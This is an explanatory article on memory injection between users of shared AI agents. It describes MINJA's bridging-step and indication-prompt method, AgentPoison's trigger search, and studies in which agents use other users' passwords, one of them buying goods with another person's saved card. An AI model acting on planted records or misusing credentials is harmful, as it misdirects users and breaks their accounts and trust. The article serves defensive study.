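# Memory injection between users of shared AI agents

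## How a shared agent memory works and what an ordinary user can do

Memory injection between users is an attack on AI agents that serve many people from one store of past interactions. An agent is a language model that plans steps, calls tools such as a database or a calendar, and may keep a memory between tasks. When a request arrives, the agent searches its memory for similar requests and uses what it did then as a guide. If everyone's requests feed the same memory, one person's request can shape the answer that another person gets a week later. This usually helps, because the agent has more cases to draw on, but an attacker can exploit it by getting the agent to store a misleading example, which the agent then follows while serving someone else.

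Several research systems work this way. *EHRAgent* (2024) describes an agent that lets clinicians question electronic health records in ordinary language. The agent writes code to query the database, runs it, corrects the errors, and draws on a long-term memory of earlier questions for examples. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), Dong, Xu and colleagues showed that someone who can only send queries to such an agent and read its answers can still plant harmful examples in its memory. They named this attack MINJA.

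A harmless invented case has the same structure. Suppose a company gives its staff an agent that checks the calendar, books rooms and confirms the bookings. It has one memory bank for the whole company. Mara, an employee, wants to keep a room called Cedar free for herself, so she wants colleagues who ask for Cedar to get another room, Birch. Tom will ask for Cedar on Thursday. Mara has no administrator rights or access to Tom's account, and can only type requests to the agent, as every employee can.

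### One turn of the memory cycle

An agent's short-term memory is the text it is using for its current task, and its long-term memory remains after the task ends. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides long-term memory into general knowledge, procedures, and "episodic" memory of particular past tasks. Episodic memory, which matters most here, is kept in a memory bank, and each item in the bank is called a record. In EHRAgent, a record contains a clinician's question, the agent's reasoning and the code it wrote. In RAP, a shopping agent that Dong and colleagues also attacked, a record contains the shopper's request and the searches and clicks that followed.

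Tom's request starts a cycle in which the agent passes his sentence through a text encoder, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. For EHRAgent and RAP, Dong and colleagues mainly used an encoder that produces 384 numbers for each text. For their question-answering agent, they used an OpenAI encoder that produces 1,536.

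The agent then compares Tom's embedding, a, with the embedding b of each stored query. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the formula multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom divides by the lengths of the arrows, so that only direction counts. For example, with embeddings of two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. A stored request for Cedar on Tuesday would score high against Tom's request for Cedar on Thursday, while a stored question about catering would score low.

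The agent keeps the k records with the highest scores, a step known as top-k retrieval. Dong and colleagues used only three records for RAP, four for EHRAgent and five for the question-answering agent. The score is based on how closely the new question matches each stored question. It does not depend on whether the stored answer was correct or, in this basic form, on who asked.

Now the agent builds the prompt, which Dong and colleagues write as a sequence:

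(q1, R1), (q2, R2), …, (qk, Rk), q

The q at the end is Tom's new query. The retrieved queries are q1 to qk, and R1 to Rk are the reasoning steps the agent produced for each, which determined its actions. The model has to supply the missing R for Tom's query, with the retrieved records serving as demonstrations.

A model imitates retrieved records because models are trained to continue text. After several worked examples that follow one pattern, the most likely continuation is another example of that pattern. The model therefore copies the format and the order of the steps, and often the conclusions, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. In *SMSR*, a proposal for defending agent memory, Sharma (2026) concludes that access controls that separate data from instructions do not fit such systems, because a retrieved record is both.

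Xiong and colleagues measured this imitation in three agents (one for health records, one for driving, one for detecting network intrusions), running mostly on the model GPT-4o-mini. The more closely a retrieved query resembled the current one, the more closely the agent's output tended to resemble the retrieved output, a pattern they call "experience-following". Part of this correlation arises because similar tasks often have similar right answers. But the driving agent also copied mistakes. When its bank contained poorly vetted records, its success rate was much lower, even where the retrieved queries closely matched the current one. A copied mistake could then enter the bank and become an example for later tasks.

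The cycle ends with a storage rule. Once the agent has answered, the rule assigns the new pair (q, R) a 1, and the agent keeps it, or a 0, and the agent discards it. Xiong and colleagues tried several such rules on EHRAgent, all starting from the same 100 records:

| Storage rule | Accuracy of EHRAgent |
|---|---|
| Add nothing to the initial records | 16.9% |
| Store every record | 13.0% |
| Store what a language model judges to be good | 31.4% |
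| Store only what a strict evaluator finds correct | 38.9% |

An operator therefore has good reason to let the memory bank grow but also to vet what goes into it. The strict evaluator in this experiment was an answer key standing in for a human judge, and a deployed agent has no answer key. The nearest substitute is the user's own verdict. In their general model of an agent, Dong and colleagues assume that the user gives feedback after each task and that the agent uses it to decide whether to store the record. This helps against honest mistakes but does little against a user who wants a bad record stored, because that same user approves it. In their experiments, EHRAgent and the question-answering agent had no such check and stored every record.

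In this example, the room-booking agent retrieves three records at a time and stores every booking that the user does not mark as wrong. Once Tom accepts his booking, it becomes a record, and the agent may retrieve it as a demonstration when the next colleague asks for Cedar.

### Who shares the bank

Memory banks differ in whose tasks they record. A private bank holds one user's history and serves only that user, as in an assistant that keeps a separate memory for each account. *AIM* (2026), a design for systems with several users and agents, enforces this separation in the search index itself, so a search on Tom's behalf cannot return Mara's private records, whatever the language model does. If every bank were private, Mara could mislead only her own agent.

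*Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a team-wide memory bank made up of workspaces that colleagues load into their own sessions. A workspace stores task specifications, tool settings and generated code, but not conversation transcripts. Owners control the workspace, stewards can edit it, and viewers can load and query it but cannot change the base version.

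That separation disappears in a simple service-wide bank, which stores all users' tasks together and may add a record from any query. Dong and colleagues assume this design. They call it common because agents need many records from diverse uses to perform well, but the examples they cite are mostly research frameworks, so the assumption is safer for experimental agents than for commercial products.

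A firm that hosts software for many customers calls each customer organisation or account a tenant and keeps the tenants' data apart. A user is an individual who signs in, and one tenant may contain thousands of them. If the maker of the room-booking agent sells it to two companies, properly isolating the two tenants stops Mara from disturbing bookings at the other company, but it does not protect Tom, who belongs to the same tenant as her. The literature sometimes blurs this distinction. Sharma warns about "multi-tenant deployments", yet the harm in question, one user's interactions changing what other users get, can occur within a single tenant. Many of the breaches of trust that researchers describe happen between colleagues, so a vendor's assurance that it isolates its customers from one another does not address them.

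Colleagues can harm each other this way without meaning to. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a single agent that serves a team or an organisation. In its leading example, a user of a medical agent explains that by "last year" she means the past twelve months, and the agent stores the exchange. A later user, who means the calendar year, asks for a count of last year's patients and gets a wrong number with no sign of the error. Across three datasets, with GPT-4o as the underlying model, innocent exchanges like this changed the later user's result in 57 to 71 per cent of runs. The researchers chose conventions that could cause errors and paired them with related tasks, so the figures show how readily a stored convention affects a later task it doesn't fit, not how often real offices run into the problem.

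### What the attacker can and cannot do

A threat model states an attacker's aims and powers. Dong and colleagues assume that the attacker is an unprivileged user. Mara, the attacker, can send queries and read the answers, but she cannot open, edit or delete anything in the memory bank, alter the agent, or change the query that Tom, the victim, types. Her records have to be in the bank before he asks. She succeeds if Tom asks for Cedar and the agent reasons as if he had asked for Birch. Cedar is the victim term and Birch is the target term. In the medical version, the terms are patient numbers, and a request for one patient's prescription returns another's, which could endanger the patient's life.

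Under these limits, Mara writes the query, but the agent writes the response. If she asks for Cedar, the agent books Cedar and stores an accurate record. If she asks for Birch, the agent stores a Birch question with a Birch booking. That record matches Tom's request less closely and would be harmless even if the agent retrieved it. Mara needs a record that pairs a Cedar question with a Birch booking, and the agent itself has to produce the booking. MINJA gets the agent to do this through a false linking step in its reasoning.

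The attacker does not see other people's queries, though in an office she can guess how colleagues phrase a room request. Sharma tests defences under the more cautious assumption that the attacker knows the embedding model, the agent's architecture and the retrieval method. Sharma also distinguishes a legitimate user, who can add a limited number of records through normal interaction, from an intruder who writes directly to the store, for instance through a misconfigured database or a stolen backup.

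Researchers studied direct editing of that second kind first. AgentPoison, an attack from 2024, works only if the attacker can place finished records in the memory bank and a special trigger phrase appears in the query at the time of the attack. Dong and colleagues object that few attackers have such access. Researchers have since tried many other routes. In *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) sort published attacks by whether the attacker can write to the store, can only send queries, or controls only a web page or document that the agent happens to read. They caution that the success rates are not directly comparable, because each study counts success in its own way.

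Prompt injection is a related but different attack, in which the attacker puts instructions into text that the model is about to read. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, where the hostile text is the user's own request, from indirect injection, where it sits in an outside source such as an email or a tool's output. In both cases the hostile text arrives during the task, and in the simplest case its influence ends with the session. The paper treats memory contamination as a separate case, in which the task is benign but the memory is already bad when the task begins. A stored record can go on misleading the agent until someone removes it. A filter that inspects Tom's message on Thursday will miss the problem, because the message is an ordinary request for a room.

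Prompt injection and memory injection can overlap, since an injected instruction can cause the agent to store something. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) therefore distinguishes immediate attacks, which take effect during the request that brought in the hostile content, from delayed attacks, whose content stays in the session's context, in memory or in a reusable skill and acts during a later request. In its experiments, current agents were vulnerable to delayed attacks even when they resisted immediate ones well. So a good score on a test of ordinary prompt injection is poor evidence that an agent's memory is safe.

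### Influence and disclosure

The integrity of a memory bank, which concerns who can influence an answer, is easily confused with its confidentiality, which concerns who can read a record. Lin and colleagues define integrity more broadly. They say that writing to memory, and later processing its contents, should preserve the information and the authority that a decision may rely on. By this definition, an authorised summariser damages integrity if it turns a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact, even when no attacker is involved.

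Mara's attack is on integrity. She learns nothing about Tom and does not need to. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) describes the corresponding attack on confidentiality, in which someone who, like Mara, can only send queries gets an agent to reveal private records of past interactions from its memory.

Protecting one property can leave the other exposed. If the company removes names and meeting titles from every record before the agent stores it, Tom's privacy improves, but a false record about Cedar works as well as before. Or if the booking agent never displays one employee's records to another but still uses them as demonstrations, Tom can't see Mara's record, but it still influences his bookings. Both harms can also occur together. In the medical attack, the agent's false reasoning leads it to give one patient's data to a person who asked about another.

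Fully separate banks would solve both problems between Mara and Tom, provided she cannot get into his account, but the company would lose the benefit that led it to share a bank. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same choice in systems where several agents work together. The agents can share all memory, which is simple but leaks private information, or each can keep its own store and learn nothing from the others.

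## How shared storage separates a record from its author's privileges

### Why teams pool what an agent learns

If a company gives every employee a private memory bank, the agent has less experience to draw on when it helps each of them. Tom's bank would hold only the few rooms he has booked, while a common bank would hold everybody's bookings, including odd cases that he will meet only once. The experiment by Xiong and colleagues on EHRAgent's storage rules showed that well-vetted records are worth having. But it varied the rule for choosing records, not the number of people who supplied them, so it doesn't show how much an agent gains from learning across users.

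Teams also want an agent to carry context from one colleague to the next. Jaime DeLanghe, chief product officer of the workplace messaging service Slack, makes this case in *Turning conversation into knowledge*, an interview on the website of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. She recalls that Slack's early research found that workplace conversations piled up without turning into knowledge, and people kept repeating themselves. She now expects agents to make sense of those conversations, and she advises firms to keep channels public unless they have a specific reason not to, because an agent cannot learn from what it cannot see. Slack and Anthropic both sell products built on this idea, and DeLanghe concedes that linking their use to better business results still takes "a lot of leaps of faith".

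One of those products is Claude Tag, an agent that works in a company's Slack channels, where any member can give it a task or redirect one that a colleague started. Anthropic's *Tag Claude in Slack* says the agent can refer on Thursday to what happened in Monday's meeting "without anyone repeating it". According to Anthropic, the agent organises its notes by channel, not by person. Members can ask it to remember something, and it also saves facts unprompted, such as decisions the channel has made. From a public channel, it can save workspace notes, which it reads in every channel, including private ones. Anyone in a channel can correct that channel's notes by talking to the agent.

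Anthropic keeps a transcript of each session that records who sent each message, and according to its *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026), an audit trail covers every memory write. An administrator can use that trail to trace a bad note afterwards. But authorship information protects the next colleague only if the prompt includes the author's name with the note, and Anthropic's account of the notes does not specify whether it does.

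### Where the author drops out

Yang and colleagues describe a shared agent with three operations, and their notation makes the loss easy to locate. After the agent serves user u, who sent request x, it has produced an output y and perhaps some actions a. A write operation W then updates the shared state S:

S_new = W(S, u, x, y, a)

When a different user u′ later sends x′, a read operation R selects what is relevant, and the agent function f produces the new output and actions:

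z = R(S_new, u′, x′)

(y′, a′) = f(u′, x′, z)

The author's identity u is an input to W, but W doesn't have to keep it. EHRAgent's records, for example, have no field for the person who asked, so the system discards the author's identity even though it is available when the record is stored.

Suppose Mara has led the agent to answer a request for Cedar with a booking for Birch, using the kind of false linking step that MINJA relies on. While she types, the system has all the facts it needs. She is signed in as Mara, her words arrive as a user's message, and she may choose a room only for herself.

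The agent then writes its reasoning and makes the booking. The idea that a Cedar request leads to Birch now appears in the agent's own output, not in Mara's message. The agent stores her query with that output but without her name. On Thursday it retrieves this record to handle Tom's request and treats it as an example of how it handled such a case. It follows the example, now with permission to book in Tom's name.

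Mara's record can influence where Tom meets, although she was never given the right to decide that and her privileges never grew, because nothing attached to the record restricts it to her. Each step is allowed on its own. Mara may send queries, the agent may write to and read from its own memory, and Tom may book Birch. The trust boundary lies between the memory bank and Tom's prompt, but a designer who thinks of the bank as the agent's own experience has no reason to put a check there.

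Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, calls mixing untrusted data with trusted data in a shared input "trust laundering." In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, he adds that companies often mistake the permanence of an agent's memory for accuracy. An old record may have lasted only because nobody removed it.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gave one version of this problem its name in computer security. It describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and choose a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also saved statistics about its own use, so the operators had given it permission to write files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the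 name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran with authority from both the customer and the operators and could not specify which to use for each file. Checking file names would not have solved this, since customers had good reasons to name files in other directories and the list of sensitive files kept changing. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a resource and permit its use. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file without already having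 it.

An agent with shared memory can be a deputy of this kind. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studies a simple case in which an agent notes down Alice's airline password while serving Alice, retrieves the note while serving Bob, and changes Alice's flight. The agent uses one person's authority while acting for another, and this can happen without an attacker.

Claude Tag avoids this in channels by working under its own accounts, which an administrator sets up. But Anthropic acknowledges that a channel member with no access to a code repository can ask the agent to read it, if the channel's profile allows the agent to. The agent then has more authority than the person instructing it. Anthropic intends this because several people may be steering one task, and no single person's permissions would always be the right ones. Administrators can limit a channel's access to what its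 least-privileged member should have, and Anthropic plans to also check the requesting user's own permissions.

Mara's attack fits Hardy's story less well. At Tymshare, the person who misled the compiler was the one running it, and the compiler's error was using the wrong permission. Mara is absent when Tom asks for Cedar, and the agent uses only Tom's permission, which allows him to book Birch. Even if the agent held capabilities only for the rooms open to Tom, it would still book the wrong one, because the error is in its reasoning about what he wants. The same problem arises when a doctor is entitled to see both patients' prescriptions. Capabilities limit the damage, but they can't detect that one permitted action has replaced another.

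### Integrity levels

The Biba model comes closer, because it concerns the quality of the information that a process takes in. Kenneth Biba set it out in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the United States Air Force. The model gives every process and every item of data a level of integrity. Its best-known policy, strict integrity, forbids a process to read data below its own level or to write data above it. With i(s) for the level of process s and i(o) for the level of data item o:

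s may read o only if i(o) ≥ i(s)

s may write o only if i(o) ≤ i(s)

These rules are the reverse of the Bell–LaPadula model for protecting secrets, under which a process may not read above its level or write below it. A system that protects secrets can therefore still let in poor data. Claude Tag's private channels can read the workspace notes but cannot add to them, which keeps private discussions private. In Biba's terms, though, the agent in a private channel is reading down, since the notes may come from any public channel. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that can only read a data warehouse from a general channel but can write to it from the data team's private one. In that set-up, a note from a conversation in a public channel can enter the prompt of an agent with greater powers. Whether the agent would act on a bad note depends on the model.

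The levels are hard to assign for the room-booking agent because Mara and Tom are both ordinary employees. If they have the same level, the agent may still read Mara's records on Tom's behalf, so the model changes nothing. If the company puts each person in a separate compartment that no one else's process may read, it has private banks again.

Biba's report also contains a more flexible rule, the low-water-mark policy. A process may read low-integrity data, but its own level then falls to match. After reading one low-integrity record, the booking agent might still be able to suggest a room to Tom but not confirm it. Anything it stored afterward would also have low integrity, so over time more and more of the bank would fall to the lowest level.

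Either rule needs something outside the process to enforce it, and current agents often lack that. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four widely used open-source agents and found that all four feed trusted and untrusted data into the same model context. Those agents run in an environment the user controls and are not team agents with a common bank. But the same merging happens whenever an agent puts Mara's record next to Tom's request, because the model processes the whole prompt together.

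### Correct records in the wrong place

Another weakness of integrity levels is that a record can cause harm without being of low quality. Yang and colleagues' study of contamination without an attacker consists entirely of such cases. They wrote 34 conventions, each reasonable for the user who stated it, and paired each with up to three later tasks on a related subject. The agent could complete all these tasks correctly without the convention in its store. They then ran each pair three times and counted how often the convention changed the later result.

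The tests covered two forms of sharing. EHRAgent, working on two hospital databases, MIMIC-III and eICU, retrieves earlier questions together with the code that answered them. MURMUR, a framework that simulates a Slack workspace, shows the agent the full history of everyone's conversations.

Yang and colleagues sort the effects into three types. In semantic contamination, the agent adopts one person's meaning for an ambiguous term. One Slack user accepted that the "general" channel was only for official announcements and let the agent post meeting notes to "random". When a later user asked for a survey in the channel with the most members, the agent posted it to "random" and halved its reach. Transformation contamination affects how the agent processes data, as when one clinician's preference for whole-number costs carries over to a query that needs full precision. Procedural contamination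 affects how the agent carries out a task. One user agreed to leave messages containing web links out of an activity count because such messages are usually automated. A later user who wanted everyone ranked by total messages got a ranking that left out messages with links.

The table gives the percentage of later runs that the convention changed. The first number in each cell is for the raw shared store, and the second is for the store after the researchers added a sanitiser.

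| Data | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (records with code) | 59 → 28 | 69 → 47 | 44 → 41 | 60 → 41 |
| eICU (records with code) | 89 → 63 | 67 → 7 | 64 → 50 | 71 → 33 |
| Slack (conversation) | 83 → 0 | 20 → 7 | 67 → 7 | 57 → 6 |

The results for each type on Slack come from only three conventions, or at most 27 runs, so the differences between types are less certain than the overall rates.

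The sanitiser uses a language model to rewrite each interaction before the agent stores it. The model keeps the request, the facts and the useful steps, and removes personal preferences, local definitions and formatting rules. If it can't separate what to keep from what to remove, the agent stores nothing. On Slack this almost eliminated the problem, because a convention existed there only as text in a message, and the agent couldn't copy it once the sanitiser had removed that text.

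In EHRAgent, the convention appeared in both the wording and the code. The sanitiser removed the sentence about rounding but left the rounding function in the stored solution, which the agent then copied. How much harm remained depended partly on how far the convention had spread through the code. A rounding rule is one function call, and a redefinition of "recent" as "within seven days" is one condition in a database query, so a tool that inspected code could in principle find either. A procedure is spread across several lines, since it determines which tables the code joins, in what order, and what it calculates along the way. The sanitiser hardly reduced procedural contamination on MIMIC-III.

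The agent's reliance on old code also mattered. The sanitiser cut transformation contamination from 67 to 7 per cent on eICU, but only from 69 to 47 per cent on MIMIC-III, although the conventions were much alike. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of MIMIC-III, which has 17 tables and often requires several joins per query. Writing new code is harder there, so the agent copies more old code. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison between two databases that may differ in other ways.

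Users would seldom notice the errors. On eICU with the raw store, 98 per cent of failures were confident wrong answers, and in only 2 per cent did the agent return nothing. On MIMIC-III, 41 per cent of failures produced no answer, which at least alerts the user. A filter for hostile content would find none in these records. They do not specify whom the convention applies to or for which task, and Yang and colleagues suggest attaching that kind of provenance to whatever the agent stores.

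### What summarising removes

Many agents store a few short notes instead of whole interactions. A language model writes these notes from a stretch of history, a step known as consolidation. The notes may not identify the source of each statement, even if the history did.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this loss "authority collapse". They treat a history as a list of texts, each paired with the role it came from (system, user, assistant or tool). Consolidation rewrites the list as plain-language notes, and the role survives only if the model happens to write it down. If a user says she lives in Seattle, the note might read "The user lives in Seattle". If an outside document makes the same claim and the user never confirms it, the note might be identical, even though only her own statement would justify changing the address in her profile.

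The researchers define the error in terms of use. Let ℓ be the correct authority label for a claim, given its source, and let Π(ℓ) be the set of uses that this label permits. Let Π̂(m) be the set of uses that the stored note m implies. Consolidation has wrongly raised the claim's authority when

Π̂(m) ⊄ Π(ℓ)

that is, when the note implies some use that the source did not permit. This is finer than a scale of integrity. A calendar tool can be completely reliable about a free slot at three o'clock without giving anyone grounds to conclude that the user wants a meeting then.

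To measure the effect, Zhan and colleagues built seven pairs of histories from each of 50 customer-service histories in existing test sets, making 350 pairs. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim and lead to the same later task, but the user states the claim directly in only one of them. In the other, it comes from a source that doesn't authorise the later action, such as a third-party report or a suggestion by the assistant. Seven language models then consolidated the histories under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from widely used memory systems.

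Authority collapse occurred at least once in 48 of the 49 combinations. On average, the models wrote a note with too much authority in 17.8 per cent of the unauthorised cases, kept the claim with its limits in 8.2 per cent, and left the claim out in the remaining 74 per cent. The one combination without a collapse had omitted all 350 claims. Omissions hid much of the problem. When the researchers marked the claim as something the model had to keep, the collapse rate under their simplest instructions rose from 21.6 to 55.8 per cent. A further instruction to preserve the speaker and any endorsement lowered it to 9.9 per cent.

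They then gave the notes directly to seven models and asked them to do the later task. The table shows how often, in per cent, a model took the action both when the source had not authorised it and when the user had.

| What the model received | Action taken without authority | Action taken with authority |
|---|---|---|
| Note without its source | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| Note that describes its source in words | 40.5 | 53.6 |
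| Note without its source, plus a correct authority label | 5.8 | 53.9 |
| Note with the strictest label of any source in the history | 5.1 | 5.1 |

Without the source, the models acted equally often in both situations, as expected if they could not tell them apart. A description in words helped only a little, while a separate label helped a great deal. The rule in the last row, which resembles Biba's low-water mark, lowers the authority of everything the agent learned alongside a single low-authority source. It prevented most of the unauthorised actions but also nearly all of the useful ones.

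The researchers also ran a complete pipeline, from history to action, in which a model assigned the labels. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, and the success rate on authorised tasks barely changed. The test used a single combination of models, in which the consolidating model had already dropped many of the claims.

However, role labels do not distinguish one colleague from another. Mara and Tom both write as users, and the policy in this benchmark treats whatever a user states directly as authorised. A system that preserved every role label would still present Mara's statement to Tom's agent as having the highest authority. A shared bank would also have to record which user was speaking.

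### Whose record it is

So and colleagues tested whether that information changes what an agent does. They used AppWorld, a simulated environment in which 99 invented people have accounts with services such as Amazon, Gmail and Venmo. The stored items were passwords, so the researchers could easily detect misuse by checking whose account each call to a service used.

They divide harm into three events. Exposure (E) means that another person's password reaches the prompt, behaviour (B) that the agent uses it, and a state change (S) that the other person's account is different afterwards. In AppWorld no later event can happen without the earlier ones, so the probabilities multiply:

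Pr[S] = Pr[E] × Pr[B | E] × Pr[S | B]

Agents do not always use the passwords they see, so a test that counts only exposure can overstate how often they use another person's account. When all 763 past logins were in a shared store, the five retrieved notes included someone else's password for 84.7 per cent of the apps that the tasks required. Yet DeepSeek Flash, one of the seven models in the study, used another person's account in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier tasks. When the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user, DeepSeek Flash used another person's account in 3 of 60 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30.

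In a deliberately harsh test, So and colleagues replaced the user's own password for one app with another person's working password, and presented the whole list as logins from the user's earlier sessions. All seven models used the wrong account, in 28 to 33 of 35 runs each, and changed something in it in 4 to 15 runs. When the list also included the user's own password, misuse fell from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and from 31 to none for Sonnet. The high rates show what agents do when the only password in memory for an app is the wrong one. The researchers do not offer them as an estimate of how often this happens in practice.

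AppWorld's official check missed some of the harm. In 29 runs, an agent passed it while using another person's account. In one of those runs, despite a tag naming the owner, DeepSeek used the other person's saved card to buy the earbuds the user had asked for, and it passed all nine tests.

To isolate the effect of ownership, So and colleagues wrote the passwords into short notes about earlier sessions and varied only whether each note named its owner. Across 305 pairs of runs, agents misused the password 92 times without the name and once with it. Nearly all of the 92 cases came from four of the seven models, and the other three rarely acted on either version. The effect doesn't depend on matching a name to a similar username. On tasks where the usernames were phone numbers, DeepSeek and Sonnet each misused 17 of 35 passwords when the note omitted the owner's name and none when it included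 the name. The researchers call this comparison exploratory because they made it their main one after collecting most of the data, but follow-up tests planned in advance gave the same result.

The effect depended on where and how the owner was named. In the list format, a tag at the end of the line reduced Grok 4.7's count from 28 runs to none, but Sonnet's only from 31 to 28. Putting the owner at the start of the line left Sonnet with 3. A general instruction to use only the requester's own passwords was less effective than this, leaving Sonnet with 25. When memory contained only the user's own passwords, naming owners in the session notes led each model to complete three to five fewer tasks.

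These results may not carry over to records like Mara's. A password belongs to one person, so the owner's name shows who may use it. But a demonstration is in the bank for other people's agents to follow, so Mara's name on it is no clear basis for rejecting it. So and colleagues did not test demonstrations, and they recommend using owner names alongside separate storage for each user, not in place of it.

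The owner's name must also be correct. When the researchers wrote the requester's name beside someone else's password in the session notes, DeepSeek used the password in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19. In the list format with the owner first, they used it in 32 and 30 runs, about as often as when no owner was named. The model processes an owner's name as text, like the rest of the note. For this reason, So and colleagues want the system to take the name from the authenticated session when it stores the record, because the signed-in user's identity is certain at that point.

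## How ordinary queries plant a false record: bridging steps and gradual shortening

Mara can write only the query half of a record, and a plain request for Cedar gives the agent no reason to book Birch. Dong and colleagues, who published MINJA at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, therefore had to work out what a record must contain to mislead another user's agent and how to make the agent write that record itself.

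### When the attacker could write the answer

Earlier research on poisoned memory dealt mainly with the first problem because it assumed the second did not arise. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, let the attacker add a few complete records, including the answers, to the store. They considered this realistic when an outside company hosts the store or the agent uses a source anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia.

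AgentPoison adds a short trigger phrase to ordinary queries and plants each one as a record paired with a harmful action, such as a sudden stop for a driving agent. The agent is meant to retrieve these records and copy the action when a later query contains the phrase, and otherwise behave normally.

An algorithm searches for a phrase that gives every query containing it a distinctive embedding. Let E(q + x) be the embedding of query q with the trigger x added, let c1 to cN be the centres of the clusters that ordinary queries form, and let m be the average embedding of the queries with the trigger. The search tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

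λ · average |E(q + x) − m| − average |E(q + x) − cn|

The first average is small when the triggered queries lie close together. The second is large when they lie far from ordinary queries, and λ sets the balance between the two. The algorithm also favours phrases that read naturally and make the model likely to produce the harmful action. The attacker needs to inspect the encoder to run the search, but the phrases often worked on other encoders too, including one from OpenAI that the researchers could not inspect.

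The planted records occupy their own region of the embedding space, so a few are enough. Chen and colleagues tested the attack on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and EHRAgent. With planted records making up less than 0.1 per cent of the store, the agents retrieved them 82 per cent of the time, and the whole attack succeeded 63 per cent of the time.

Mara has no such access and no way to put a trigger phrase in Tom's request. MINJA relies instead on a word that the victim will use anyway, in this case "Cedar". But the planted record must then compete with every honest request for Cedar, whereas AgentPoison's records face little competition. The two attacks have since become the usual test cases, and *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) observes that existing work on defences tends to focus on attacks of these types.

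### The record MINJA aims for

Let qv be an ordinary query that contains the victim term v, and let Rt be the reasoning that would suit the same query if it contained the target term t instead. The attacker wants the bank to hold

(qv, [b, Rt])

where b is the bridging step, a false statement that connects v to t. In Mara's case, qv is a plain request for Cedar. The response opens with a remark to the effect that Birch has taken Cedar's place, and continues with the usual steps for booking Birch.

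The bridging step b makes the record read as a sensible response to unusual circumstances. Without it, the record would pair a question about one room with reasoning about another, and Dong and colleagues argue that a model could not reliably follow such a jump. The argument is plausible, but their experiments never remove the bridging step, so the results don't show how much of the attack's success depends on it.

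The bridging step has to be general because the attacker does not know what the victim will ask. Tom might want to book Cedar, move a meeting out of it or find out how many chairs it has. A statement that connects the two rooms applies to all of these requests, while a statement about one booking on one day would apply to only one. The agent can work out the remaining steps itself.

The false connection also has to come at the start of the response, because a language model writes its answer in order and each part depends on what it has already written. If the agent begins its response to Tom by copying the false connection, everything that follows concerns Birch, whereas if it first looks up Cedar in the calendar, it has already started the correct task.

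The stored query, on the other hand, should look like any other. The agent chooses records by comparing queries, so extra text in Mara's query makes it less similar to Tom's. Suppose that an embedding had only two numbers, the first for how much a text is about booking a room and the second for how much it is about where the company keeps its bookings. Tom's plain request might be (1, 0). The other scores might then look like this:

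| Stored query | Invented embedding | Cosine similarity to Tom's request |
|---|---|---|
| Mara's request with a long false explanation | (3, 4) | 0.60 |
| Mara's request with one false sentence | (4, 3) | 0.80 |
| A colleague's honest request for Cedar | (12, 5) | 0.92 |
| Mara's request with nothing added | (1, 0) | 1.00 |

The room-booking agent retrieves three records, so if three colleagues have made honest requests like the one in the table, Mara's plain query will reach Tom's prompt but her two longer ones won't. Because she can't predict Tom's exact wording, she would have a better chance if she planted several different plain requests for Cedar. Dong and colleagues used 10 or 15 different queries for each pair of victim and target terms.

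They tested four kinds of false connection, each with nine pairs of terms:

| Agent and data | What the bridging step claims | What the agent then does | Attack queries per pair | Times shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | One patient's data is now under another's number | Looks up the second patient | 15 | 4 |
| EHRAgent, eICU | A data error put one drug under another's name | Looks up the second drug | 15 | 5 |
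| RAP, online shop | The product is out of stock | Buys a different product | 15 | 5 |
| Question answering, MMLU | A word in the question is unsafe, so the answer needs encoding | Moves its answer four letters along the alphabet | 10 | 5 |

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Each question has four options, A to D, so moving the answer by four letters always gives a letter that isn't an option, and any honest user would notice. The test shows whether an agent will adopt a planted rule, but the error is too obvious for the test to show much about whether the harm would go unnoticed.

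The other three claims are harder to spot. Each describes the state of a company's or hospital's data and comes from a user with no authority over that data. EHRAgent could have checked by searching for the first patient's number, and it would have found that the data was still there. In the example that Dong and colleagues publish, its code searched only for the second patient.

### Getting the agent to write the false reasoning

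The simplest way to put a false connection into the agent's reasoning is to state it in the query. The attacker appends an indication prompt to an ordinary query. This prompt is a chain of statements that starts from the false connection and leads to the target. The agent accepts the statements as information from the user and repeats the connection in its own words as the first step of its response. Dong and colleagues wrote one indication prompt for each of the four datasets and reused it for every pair, so an attacker with a form that works can apply it to new victims with little effort.

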